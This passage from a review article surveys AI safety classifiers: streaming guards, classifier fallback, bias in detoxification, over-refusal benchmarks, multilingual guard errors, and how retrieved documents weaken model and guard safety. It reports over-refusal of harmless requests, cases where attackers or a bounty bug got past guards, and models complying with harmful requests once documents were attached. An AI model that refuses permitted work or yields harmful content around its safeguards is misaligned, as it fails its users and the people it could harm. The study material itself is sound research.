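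Harmful passages were particularly hard to detect in long messages. If 10 consecutive tokens in a 10,000-token document score 5 and all the others score −1, the average is −0.99, which gives no sign of the harmful passage. One of the new probes instead takes the highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens, which here is 5. But longer texts contain more such groups, so there are more chances of a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues also concede that their methods hardly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the guard.

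### Qwen3Guard: where does the harm begin?

Alibaba's Qwen team released a guard that anyone can run beside another chatbot, whereas the probes from Anthropic and Google each work inside one company's models. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, one that judges complete texts and one that judges a reply as it streams. Both come in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

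The streaming version has two classifier heads. One checks the user's message at its final token, and the other checks the reply at every token. Each labels the text safe, controversial or unsafe, and assigns a category such as violence or self-harm. "Controversial" covers text that some services would allow and others wouldn't, so a developer can choose to block it (strict mode) or let it through (loose mode).

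The streaming guard keeps its earlier calculations, so it processes each token only once. The other version would have to start again from the first token whenever new text arrived, so checking a 512-token reply after every 32 tokens would mean reading 4,352 tokens in total.

To train the second head, Zhao and colleagues needed to know where each harmful reply first becomes harmful. They cut the reply after each token and had several models continue it from there. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, that token became a candidate for the point where the harm begins.

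This test alone marks the start of the harm too early. After a harmful request, a model may go on to write something dangerous even if the reply so far is only "There are several ways to do this." The second test therefore uses a large language model to judge only the unfinished text, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The first token that fails both tests marks the boundary, and every later token gets the harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues address the same problem through the weights in their training formula, so they don't have to label individual tokens.

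Qwen3Guard flags a streaming reply only after it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. On English replies, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version, which judges unfinished text, has an average F1 of 81.1, slightly below the 83.9 of the version that classifies complete replies.

Both averages somewhat overstate real-world performance, because they use whichever mode scores better on each test, while a real service has to pick one mode in advance. On user messages, for example, the streaming version's strict mode scores 85.7 on one dataset and 74.0 on another, while its loose mode scores 75.5 and 80.3. F1 on datasets full of harmful examples also doesn't measure how often the guard would interrupt ordinary users, so these scores aren't comparable with Anthropic's refusal rates.

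One of Qwen3Guard's categories covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events and public figures. The guard has no sources to check claims against, so it may detect a sensitive subject more reliably than a false statement about it.

### How much gets out before the stop

An output classifier can correctly flag a reply as harmful but stop it too late, after the user has read harmful text. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with 10,000 outputs from attacks, of which their system blocked 96.7%. For each reply that the output classifier stopped, they had a language model judge the text a user would already have read. The model judged this text harmful in 117 cases. Counting these late stops as failures raises the share of attacks that may have succeeded from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

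To test Qwen3Guard, people marked the sentence in which each of 813 replies first became unsafe or controversial. The guard first flagged the reply in that sentence about 86% of the time. Another 569 examples included the model's long, disorganised reasoning before its answer. In these, the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens only 66.8% of the time.

During Anthropic's bounty programme, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. One report that benefited from this error looked at first like a universal jailbreak.

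The system can avoid such leaks by holding back the newest text. Zhao and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard with CARE, a method that keeps the last 40 tokens in a buffer. When the guard flags something, CARE deletes the recent text and prompts the model to reflect on the problem and try again, up to five times. With a 4-billion-parameter chatbot in its ordinary mode, this raised the share of replies rated safe from 47.5% to 85.7% with one judge and from 64.7% to 95.7% with another. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. The second judge is more independent, because the first comes from the same family of models that helped to label the training data.

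CARE comes closer to steering because a flag changes what the model writes next. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work feed the classifier's signals directly into the choice of words, as Director did in 2022.

### After a classifier fires

Stopping a reply frustrates users whose requests were harmless, so some companies now switch to another model instead. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this approach for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026 with unusually strict guards. Classifiers check both requests and outputs during the conversation. If a classifier flags either one, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows outside developers how to do the same in their own products, including for streamed replies.

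This makes each false alarm less disruptive, and Anthropic accepted many more of them in return. It deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the guards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

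At launch, Fable 5's guards blocked nearly every question about biology and sent it to a substitute model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut these switches by about 85% in its own tests by adding new training data and rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. By then the substitute was the newer Claude Opus 5, which still receives questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for those it misses.

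The news site Tech Jack Solutions reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That upper bound is 100 times the 0.05% refusal rate of the system with the probe. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one session can contain many requests and Fable 5's rules cover much more ground. Still, the gap suggests that what developers choose to block affects users at least as much as how they design the classifier.

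OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* also describes a system with more than one stage, in which small, fast classifiers select content for a slower reasoning model to check. The slower check sometimes runs while the user is already receiving the reply. This avoids a wait, but the user may see unsafe content before the system stops the reply.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had begun testing a system in ChatGPT that moves sensitive and emotional messages to a model designed to handle them with more care (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system switches models one message at a time. It resembles Fable 5's fallback, but is meant to give a better answer rather than to withhold a capability.

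Anthropic does not say in either of its posts on Fable 5 whether the classifiers also scan the search results the model receives, even though retrieved text can cause a guard model to make errors. Qwen3Guard has one head for the user's message and one for the reply, but none for retrieved passages.

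## The detoxification studies: errors and side effects of safety classifiers

A low average refusal rate, like that of Anthropic's guard with the probe, doesn't show whose harmless text the guard blocks. Two studies from 2021 examined this for earlier methods. In both, researchers used toxicity classifiers to "detoxify" a language model, or make it write less abusive text, and then asked people to judge the results.

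### Scores near zero

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared three detoxification methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter DeepMind model. The first, a training filter, removes every document that Perspective API scores above a toxicity limit. At the strictest limit, 22% of the documents remained. The second, an output filter, has the model write up to four continuations and keeps the first one that a separate classifier scores below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-scoring one if none does. The third, PPLM, steers the model's internal state before it generates each token.

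The table shows the chance that Perspective API rates at least one of 25 continuations as toxic, using the sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

| Method | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

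The output filter was the best single method, although it could only choose among four drafts. PPLM did much worse after toxic openings than in the tests by Gehman and colleagues, who used a different model and fewer continuations.

Annotators then rated 300 continuations for each version of the model, with at least three people judging each text. Their average ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods do reduce toxicity. But a high score became a worse and worse sign of it. Among continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75, people found fewer toxic ones as the methods grew stronger. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that the classifier considered likely to be toxic were false positives. (With all three methods combined, only three texts scored that high, so the result for that version means little.)

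Many of the false positives mentioned minorities. Of the strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Other false positives occurred because the test cuts each continuation after 20 tokens, which can leave the first letters of a harmless word looking like a swear word. Scores were closer to people's ratings when the texts were longer.

### Lost coverage

Welbl and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models could still predict text about different groups well. They measured the models' loss on human-written text. Loss is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gives to each token, so a higher loss means that the model predicts the text less well.

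Before the training data was filtered, the loss was almost the same for Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Afterwards, it was higher for actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans) and the largest increase after it. Filtering therefore created some gaps between groups and widened another. The loss on tweets in African-American English was already higher than on tweets in White-Aligned English (5.53 compared with 4.77), and it rose more.

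A shortage of training text is an unlikely explanation, because each model trained on about 77 million examples and the strictest filter left 78 million documents. The kind of text removed seems to matter more than the amount. The filtered model was also worse at recognising abuse. A toxicity classifier built on its internal state had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the original model.

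The output filter seemed much fairer, since it raised the loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. But Welbl and colleagues prove that loss can hardly detect bias in such a filter. If the filter lets through every kind of text at least a fraction ε of the time, the loss per token can rise by at most

−ln(ε) / n

where n is the length of the text in tokens. Suppose a filter rejects 99 of every 100 texts that mention actresses and accepts everything else. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss rises by no more than 0.046, even though actresses have almost vanished from the output. A large increase for one group is evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't show that the filter is fair.

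The automatic evaluator was itself biased against African-American English. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, it put the unfiltered model's chance of a toxic continuation at 0.72 after African-American English and 0.59 after White-Aligned English. For the filtered model, the figures were 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters found hardly any difference between the dialects, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after. They judged only 100 texts per setting, so they could have missed a small difference.

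### The same tweet in two dialects

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and an output filter that picks the least toxic of ten drafts. They used harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and versions of the same tweets in African-American English, so the subject matter can't explain a difference in results between the two.

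They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. When perplexity doubles, the model gives each token half as much probability on average. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. This ratio climbed to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi. At GeDi's usual exponent of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so they used 0.3 for the main comparison.

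Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of plain GPT-2, using the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts. They judged every method less toxic than GPT-2, but quality usually fell, and it fell more when the prompt was in African-American English. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject after such prompts, and crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic only half as often as they did after prompts in White-Aligned English.

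In one example prompt, the writer confronts a man who is being disrespectful to a woman. When the prompt was in White-Aligned English, PPLM continued it with an attempt to make the man leave. When it was in African-American English, PPLM wrote about being "in heaven" and coming from Michigan. Xu and colleagues note that some of the damage comes from training on website comments and testing on tweets. They warn that speakers of African-American English might have to change how they write to get a usable reply.

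### How a shortcut becomes a ban

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labelled data. Much online abuse targets minorities, so words for these groups appear unusually often in comments labelled as toxic. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English also mistake harmless comments in that dialect for abuse. A classifier can therefore reduce its training errors by treating these words, or the dialect, as evidence of abuse. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes the same problem in defences against malicious instructions. The paper points out that if the training data has no harmless texts that look like attacks, training never penalises the model for rejecting them.

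Guidance can amplify this effect until the model almost never writes a word that the classifier scores as more likely safe than unsafe. Suppose a sentence begins "My brother is" and a classifier gives "gay" a safety score of 0.60 and "tall" 0.95 (both numbers are invented). Director's formula multiplies the ratio of the two words' probabilities by (0.60/0.95)^γ. At γ = 1, "gay" keeps 63% of its probability relative to "tall". At γ = 5 it keeps 10%, and at γ = 30, about one part in a million.

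If a model stops mentioning gay people, an evaluator trained on similar data scores this as an improvement. The toxicity score falls because there are fewer false alarms, and it doesn't distinguish this from a real reduction in abuse. The classifier that evaluated Director shared this weakness. Welbl and colleagues used separate classifiers to filter and evaluate outputs, instead of Perspective API for both, but the two had learned from online comments, where the same words accompany abuse. They doubt that people would find the text less toxic if the scores fell further.

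Reward models can have a similar bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models' scores matched human preferences about 4% less often for the African American Language texts, and were frequently lower for them. The models also favoured replies in White Mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language. A system that uses such a model to choose among drafts, or trains on its scores, would reproduce that preference.

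### A million replies

Even for a classifier without these shortcuts, the share of false alarms grows as harmful text becomes rarer. Suppose that 1,000 of a million replies are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 950 harmful replies and 4,995 harmless ones. Only 16% of the 5,945 blocked replies were harmful. In general, this share, called precision, is

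precision = π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f)

where π is the share of replies that are harmful, d the share of harmful replies the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless replies it flags. Catching all 1,000 harmful replies would raise precision only to 17%. Lowering f to 0.05% would raise it to 66%.

The formula helps explain why high scores became less reliable after detoxification. If a better model writes only 100 harmful replies in a million, the same classifier's precision drops from 16% to about 2% because there are fewer harmful replies to detect.

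*HALLMARK* (2026) measured this effect in tools that look for invented citations. When about 2% of citations are invented, only one in every 6 to 10 citations that the best tools flag is actually invented. For the most aggressive tools, it is fewer than one in 35, although they catch at least 87% of the invented citations.

An average user barely notices 4,995 false alarms in a million replies, but they can be serious for a minority. If 20,000 of the harmless replies mention a group that the classifier associates with abuse, and half the false alarms are among them, the system would block 12.5% of harmless replies about that group and 0.26% of the others. The overall false-alarm rate would still be 0.5%.

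### Needless refusals in 2026

Chat models without a separate classifier can also refuse harmless requests. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a video game question, "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", which a model may refuse because of the word "kill".

How often models refuse harmless prompts depends heavily on the test. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent prompts from ten public collections to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal if two judge models agreed that it was one. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection from 2023, and 15.2% to 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject. Developers have had years to train against the older test, so low refusal rates on it don't show that the problem is solved.

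Jordan also recorded blocks by a provider's classifier separately. On the hard part of another collection, OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. The classifier accounted for about three-quarters of the unanswered requests. These collections consist of prompts that look dangerous, so the rates can't be compared with refusal rates for ordinary traffic.

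Neither LaMDA's safety score nor a guard model can detect this problem. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that Meta's Llama Guard 3 correctly labels a needless refusal as safe.

### Guards in eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested whether current guards still rely on words. They gave five open systems two kinds of statements in eleven languages. Some were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it. The others were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. The table shows some of the percentage error rates for Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters, counting only "unsafe" as a flag) and PolyGuard (7 billion parameters).

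| Language | Harmless text flagged: Qwen3Guard | Harmless text flagged: PolyGuard | Hate missed: Qwen3Guard | Hate missed: PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 60.7 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| Polish | 31.1 | 63.9 | 18.6 | 2.9 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9 | 56.7 | 77.1 | 40.0 |

Both guards flag less Hindi text of every kind, including hate, so their low false positive rates in Hindi don't show that they treat Hindi speakers most fairly. PolyGuard produces more false positives in Arabic than in any other language, and it also misses more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi.

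Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranked hateful statements above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold (AUC), and compared this with the accuracy of native speakers. The systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had called 55% of the harmless statements hateful. A larger model helped in most languages, but not where improvement was most needed. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an average AUC of 0.81 across nine languages, compared with 0.65 for the smallest version, but AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi.

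This is a harsh test, because both guards judge requests to a chatbot and neither specialises in hate speech. The three researchers also have ties to a company that develops the behaviour-based detection the paper recommends. However, *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found similar errors in five commercial moderation services, using over five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much speech opposing hate, and missed hateful messages in coded language.

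The evidence on dialects is less uniform. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested how the text filters of image generators respond to dialect and to typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount. The errors had little effect, while dialect often shifted the results substantially. But Indian English had almost no effect, so unfamiliar grammar alone can't be the cause. For chat models, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that users who stated their identity outright triggered refusals, whereas those who wrote in African-American English or Singlish did not. The bias found in 2021 may therefore persist in some filters without appearing as refusals by the chat model.

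Differences between languages also look smaller in some tests of whole systems. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human annotators found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, with the largest weaknesses against jailbreaks.

### Finer categories, written rules and context

Developers reply that finer categories and more context would reduce these problems, which they don't consider inherent in safety classifiers. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues argued for distinguishing types of toxicity and for less biased classifiers. Anthropic's more detailed list of harmless uses in biology is a recent success for this approach.

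An extra severity level does little by itself to help a guard model distinguish hate from a quotation of hate. The smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 40% to 50% of the harmless look-alikes in ten languages when Sabadin and colleagues counted only the label "unsafe", and 78% to 85% when they also counted "controversial".

Written rules seem more promising. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derived safety rules from AI regulations and policy documents and tested guards in 13 language settings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each text. On requests disguised as professional enquiries, it caught 72% of the violations and flagged almost none of the harmless requests. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, caught 4% of the violations.

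The comparison overstates the benefit of rules, since gpt-oss-safeguard is also a larger model, and some of the rules concern the legal duties of AI developers, which the fixed categories weren't meant to cover. Classifiers given rules still made both kinds of error. On simpler requests, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% of violations but wrongly flagged 27% of harmless requests that mentioned the same dangerous subject. On replies, it missed 56% of violations. Zhao and colleagues trained their own guard, BabelGuard, on data made in the same way as the test. The version that reads rules caught 97% of the disguised violations but flagged 19% of the disguised harmless requests.

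Context also reduces mistaken refusals. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested audio-input models on harmless queries that seem dangerous. On average, Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of them and Qwen3-Omni 48.8%. When the researchers added a written description of the background, the refusal rate fell in every model. Real users seldom provide such a description, so a system would have to obtain that information itself. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) found that detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning made guards more robust, but often required too much computation to be practical.

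Developers can also add the harmless examples that training data often lacks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes multilingual data meant to stop a guard model from treating any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. Adjusting the classifier's threshold does not replace better data. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a widely used toxicity classifier penalised African-American English more than standard English at every threshold.

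The improvement must also be large for most of the replies a guard blocks to be harmful. In the example with a million replies, halving the false alarms would raise precision from 16% to 28%. The false alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of about five for half the blocked replies to be harmful.

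## What retrieved text does to safe behaviour

Written rules help only if the model is given the right ones. A developer with hundreds of rules can use search to select those that fit the conversation, and can retrieve examples of good replies the same way. Since 2025, however, several studies have found that ordinary documents can make models less safe. Models that refuse a harmful request on its own comply more often when the input also contains a relevant page.

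### Retrieved examples and guidelines

Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, retrieved examples of safe replies. When a user writes something offensive, the system searches 42,000 conversations from ProsocialDialog, a collection of unsafe remarks with constructive answers. It puts the most similar conversations above the current one in the model's input, and the model tends to continue the pattern. For example, a sexist remark retrieves conversations in which someone answered a sexist remark well. The model needs no extra training, so a developer who discovers a new problem after release can add examples that deal with it.

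Most of the tests used OPT, the family of Meta models behind BlenderBot 3. A safety classifier rated 62.9% of the 6.7-billion-parameter version's replies to ProsocialDialog test conversations as safe, and the share rose as the researchers added examples. People also compared replies from the 30-billion-parameter version with and without ten retrieved examples. They found the reply with examples more prosocial in 71% of comparisons and the reply without them in 9%. On DiaSafety, a collection of provocations, the figures were 57% and 14%.

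Randomly chosen examples also made replies safer, and on DiaSafety, examples found by keyword search weren't clearly better. Part of the benefit therefore comes from showing the model constructive answers, whether or not they fit the conversation. The examples made replies less varied. The paper's abstract reports no loss of engagingness, but on ProsocialDialog people found plain OPT more engaging (46% to 35%). On DiaSafety they preferred the version with examples (54% to 27%).

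*Dialguide* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2022) retrieves rules instead of examples. Each guideline has a condition and an action, such as "If someone boasts about driving drunk, say that it endangers others" (an invented example). The search finds guidelines whose condition fits the conversation, and a model then either writes a reply that follows one of them or checks whether a draft reply follows one.

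Relevant guidelines are hard to find by keyword. Gupta and colleagues gave each method ten candidate guidelines per conversation. The best trained model placed 78% of the relevant ones in its top three, compared with 31% for keyword search and the 30% expected from picking three at random. Keyword search can miss a guideline about "learning a musical instrument" when the conversation is about the piano, because the two may share no words. The test was also especially hard for keyword search because it had helped to select the candidates.

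Checking a draft worked better. The best model judged correctly 90.8% of the time whether a reply followed its guideline. Accuracy was still 89.2% when the test included replies that people had edited slightly to break the guideline. But this kind of check can't enforce a guideline that the search missed.

### Harmful questions with Wikipedia attached

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) sent 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without retrieved text. For each question, keyword search supplied the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. They used Meta's Llama Guard 2 to assess whether the replies were safe. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with the retrieved text, and large increases in unsafe replies were common. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

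An and colleagues checked whether dangerous text in Wikipedia could explain the unsafe replies. They had two models inspect the paragraphs and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies for six of the models tested.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
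|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Unsafe documents had a much larger effect, but they were so rare that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies followed safe documents. Most of the unsafe documents were about malware, so the last two columns cover different questions, and some of the gap between them may come from the subject.

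The researchers also considered how safe a model is without documents and how well it uses them. Both affect its safety with documents. The models ranked in much the same order with documents as without. Gemma-7B appeared to withstand the documents, but largely because it used them poorly. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, while every other model refused less than 5%.

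An and colleagues found two patterns in a sample of unsafe replies given when the retrieved documents were safe. Some replies used harmless facts from the documents in harmful ways, such as one that turned a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Others added harmful details from the model's training, despite instructions to use only the documents.

The documents also disrupted one kind of attack. An and colleagues used software to find strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer questions it normally refused. Most of these strings stopped working once the input included documents.

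This study doesn't fully isolate the effect of the documents, because the instructions changed along with them. The label "safe" is also uncertain. A paragraph counted as safe even if one of the two models flagged it, so some of these paragraphs may have contained usable answers.

### On the right topic, without the answer

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) dealt with the second problem by choosing the documents themselves. They started with Wikipedia articles that contain dangerous information and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write questions that these articles answer. They then put 346 of the questions to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a set of documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents.

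A reply counted as unsafe if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. All five models gave unsafe replies most often when the documents contained the answer, and least often when the documents were random. When the documents were on the same topic but did not contain the answer, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen2.5-7B was clearly less safe.

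The next table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly. This differs from the share of unsafe replies because the classifiers passed some correct answers, including descriptions of historical events.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
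| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The models were less likely to answer when given random documents than when given none, often because they replied that the documents didn't cover the subject. For example, Phi-4 refused one question about causing fatal car accidents as inappropriate when it had no documents. When given documents about gardening, it only pointed out that they didn't mention the subject. This second kind of refusal gives little protection, since a better search might supply the missing information.

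A harmless document can contribute to a harmful reply. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B refused to answer a question about dispersing a chemical agent. When given documents on the topic that lacked the answer, it noted that the information was missing but listed steps anyway. When given random documents, it noted that the information was missing and gave no steps.

The size of these effects depends on the classifier that measures them. Google's ShieldGemma flagged 4% of the replies about cyberattacks, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 24%. The overall trends were similar for all three classifiers, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than any single rate of unsafe replies.

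### Pages that warn against the harm

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) used real web pages instead of Wikipedia. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 pages and rated each page from 1 (opposes the harmful act) to 5 (helps with it). GPT-4o then scored the replies of eight open models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The study did not involve hostile instructions hidden in a page, which can also make a model misbehave.

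| What the model received | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Request only | 1.80 |
| Request with a relevant page pasted in | 2.47 |
| Request with an instruction to fetch the relevant page | 2.66 |
| Instruction to fetch the relevant page, then the request in the next turn | 2.44 |
| Request with an instruction to fetch an irrelevant page | 1.72 |

Even pages that opposed the harm raised the average to 2.25, while the most helpful pages raised it to 2.91. In one case, a model refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page to read, but wrote a detailed one after fetching a fire warden's page about evacuation and incident reports.

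Nawal and colleagues report that opposing pages increased harmful compliance by 25%. That figure is the rise of 0.45 points divided by the starting score of 1.80, but the scale begins at 1, so the percentage has no simple meaning. The rise averaged 0.70 points in the four Qwen2.5 models and 0.20 in the other four.

The results match those of Indira Saravanan and Fraser for the three models both teams tested. Opposing pages raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.93 points, but changed Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.17 and Gemma-3-12B's by −0.05. The effect of relevant but unhelpful text varies greatly between models.

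The researchers also tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Opposing pages raised every model's score, but by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, compared with 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the figures are weak evidence of the effect's size in current assistants.

### Agents that decide when to search

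In the experiments above, the models received a page or an instruction to fetch one. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents that decide for themselves whether to search. They built the agents from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Some agents searched Wikipedia and others the open web.

Without search, the five models refused an average of 90% of harmful requests from two collections. They refused 71% with Wikipedia and 69% or 72% with the open web, depending on the agent software. These are unweighted averages of the published rates. Adding search sometimes reduced refusals more than deliberately removing a model's safeguards did. On the BBQ bias test, Llama 3.2 refused 80% of prompts without search and 50% with Wikipedia, while a copy altered to suppress refusals still refused 74% without search.

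Yu and colleagues then varied the Wikipedia search in agents built on Llama 3.2. Retrieving a single document caused most of the drop in safety, and further searches lowered it only a little more. Raising the share of relevant documents found from 16.8% to 49.7% didn't make the agent less safe and sometimes made it slightly safer. Search made no significant difference to the safety scores on 250 harmless prompts.

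The researchers conclude from these tests that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens safety, largely regardless of its content. The results with irrelevant and random documents contradict this as a general claim. The software that ran the agents also gave them extra instructions, so those instructions as well as the documents could have reduced refusals.

### Guard classifiers change their verdicts

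Adding a separate guard classifier may not solve the problem, because many guards are language models too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each of five guards, three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, changed its verdict when Wikipedia paragraphs accompanied the user's message. Harmless paragraphs don't make a dangerous request safer, so the verdict should stay the same.

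The guards changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9% of the 6,795 harmful requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, on 24% of requests, and about 90% of its changes were errors. For every 100 harmful requests, it missed about 22 that it had caught before and caught about 2 that it had missed before.

The pattern reversed for harmless requests that look dangerous. The guards changed about 14% of these verdicts, but only a third of the changes were for the worse. She et al. suggest that encyclopedia text pushes guards towards "safe" verdicts. Raising the flagging threshold would have a similar effect.

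The researchers also had the guards judge each of 54,179 replies from eight models twice, once with the documents and once without. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. People checked 150 of these changes and judged that 64% went from right to wrong.

One document was enough to cause most of the changes. Random paragraphs changed more of Llama Guard 4's verdicts on user messages than relevant paragraphs did. Random documents tended to make chat models safer, however, so guards can fail for different reasons from the chat models they protect.

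### Which explanations fit

Long inputs may make models less safe, perhaps because safety training uses mostly short requests, but length alone does not explain the effect of retrieved documents. In both experiments that compared them, random documents were less harmful than relevant ones. An and colleagues found that unsafe replies increased with the number of documents, but all their documents were relevant, so each one added material on the dangerous topic as well as length.

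In the random-document tests, a model may decline because it finds nothing useful, which could hide a real loss of caution. The tests rule out length alone as the cause, but leave open the narrower explanation that models have had too little safety training on answering from documents. Guard classifiers react even to random text, so an unfamiliar form of input remains a plausible cause for them.

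A second explanation is that the instruction to use a page competes with the training to refuse. The instruction alone isn't enough to make models more harmful, because models that fetched irrelevant pages became no more harmful, but it does seem to strengthen the effect of a relevant page. When Nawal and colleagues moved the fetching to an earlier turn, before the harmful request, average harmfulness fell from 2.66 to 2.44, even with the same page. Adding a harmless exchange without moving the fetching produced only about a third of that reduction. The researchers conclude that a model becomes less likely to refuse once it has begun to act on a harmful request.

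Retrieved text could also bring in its own bias. Yu and colleagues scored replies from 1 to 5, with lower scores for replies that followed stereotypes. The average across two bias tests fell from 4.1 without search to 3.1 with it. They report that wider web access goes with more bias, but in ten comparisons using the same agent software, the web scored lower than Wikipedia in five and higher in five. If biased web pages were the main cause, the open web should have scored lower than Wikipedia, which is edited.

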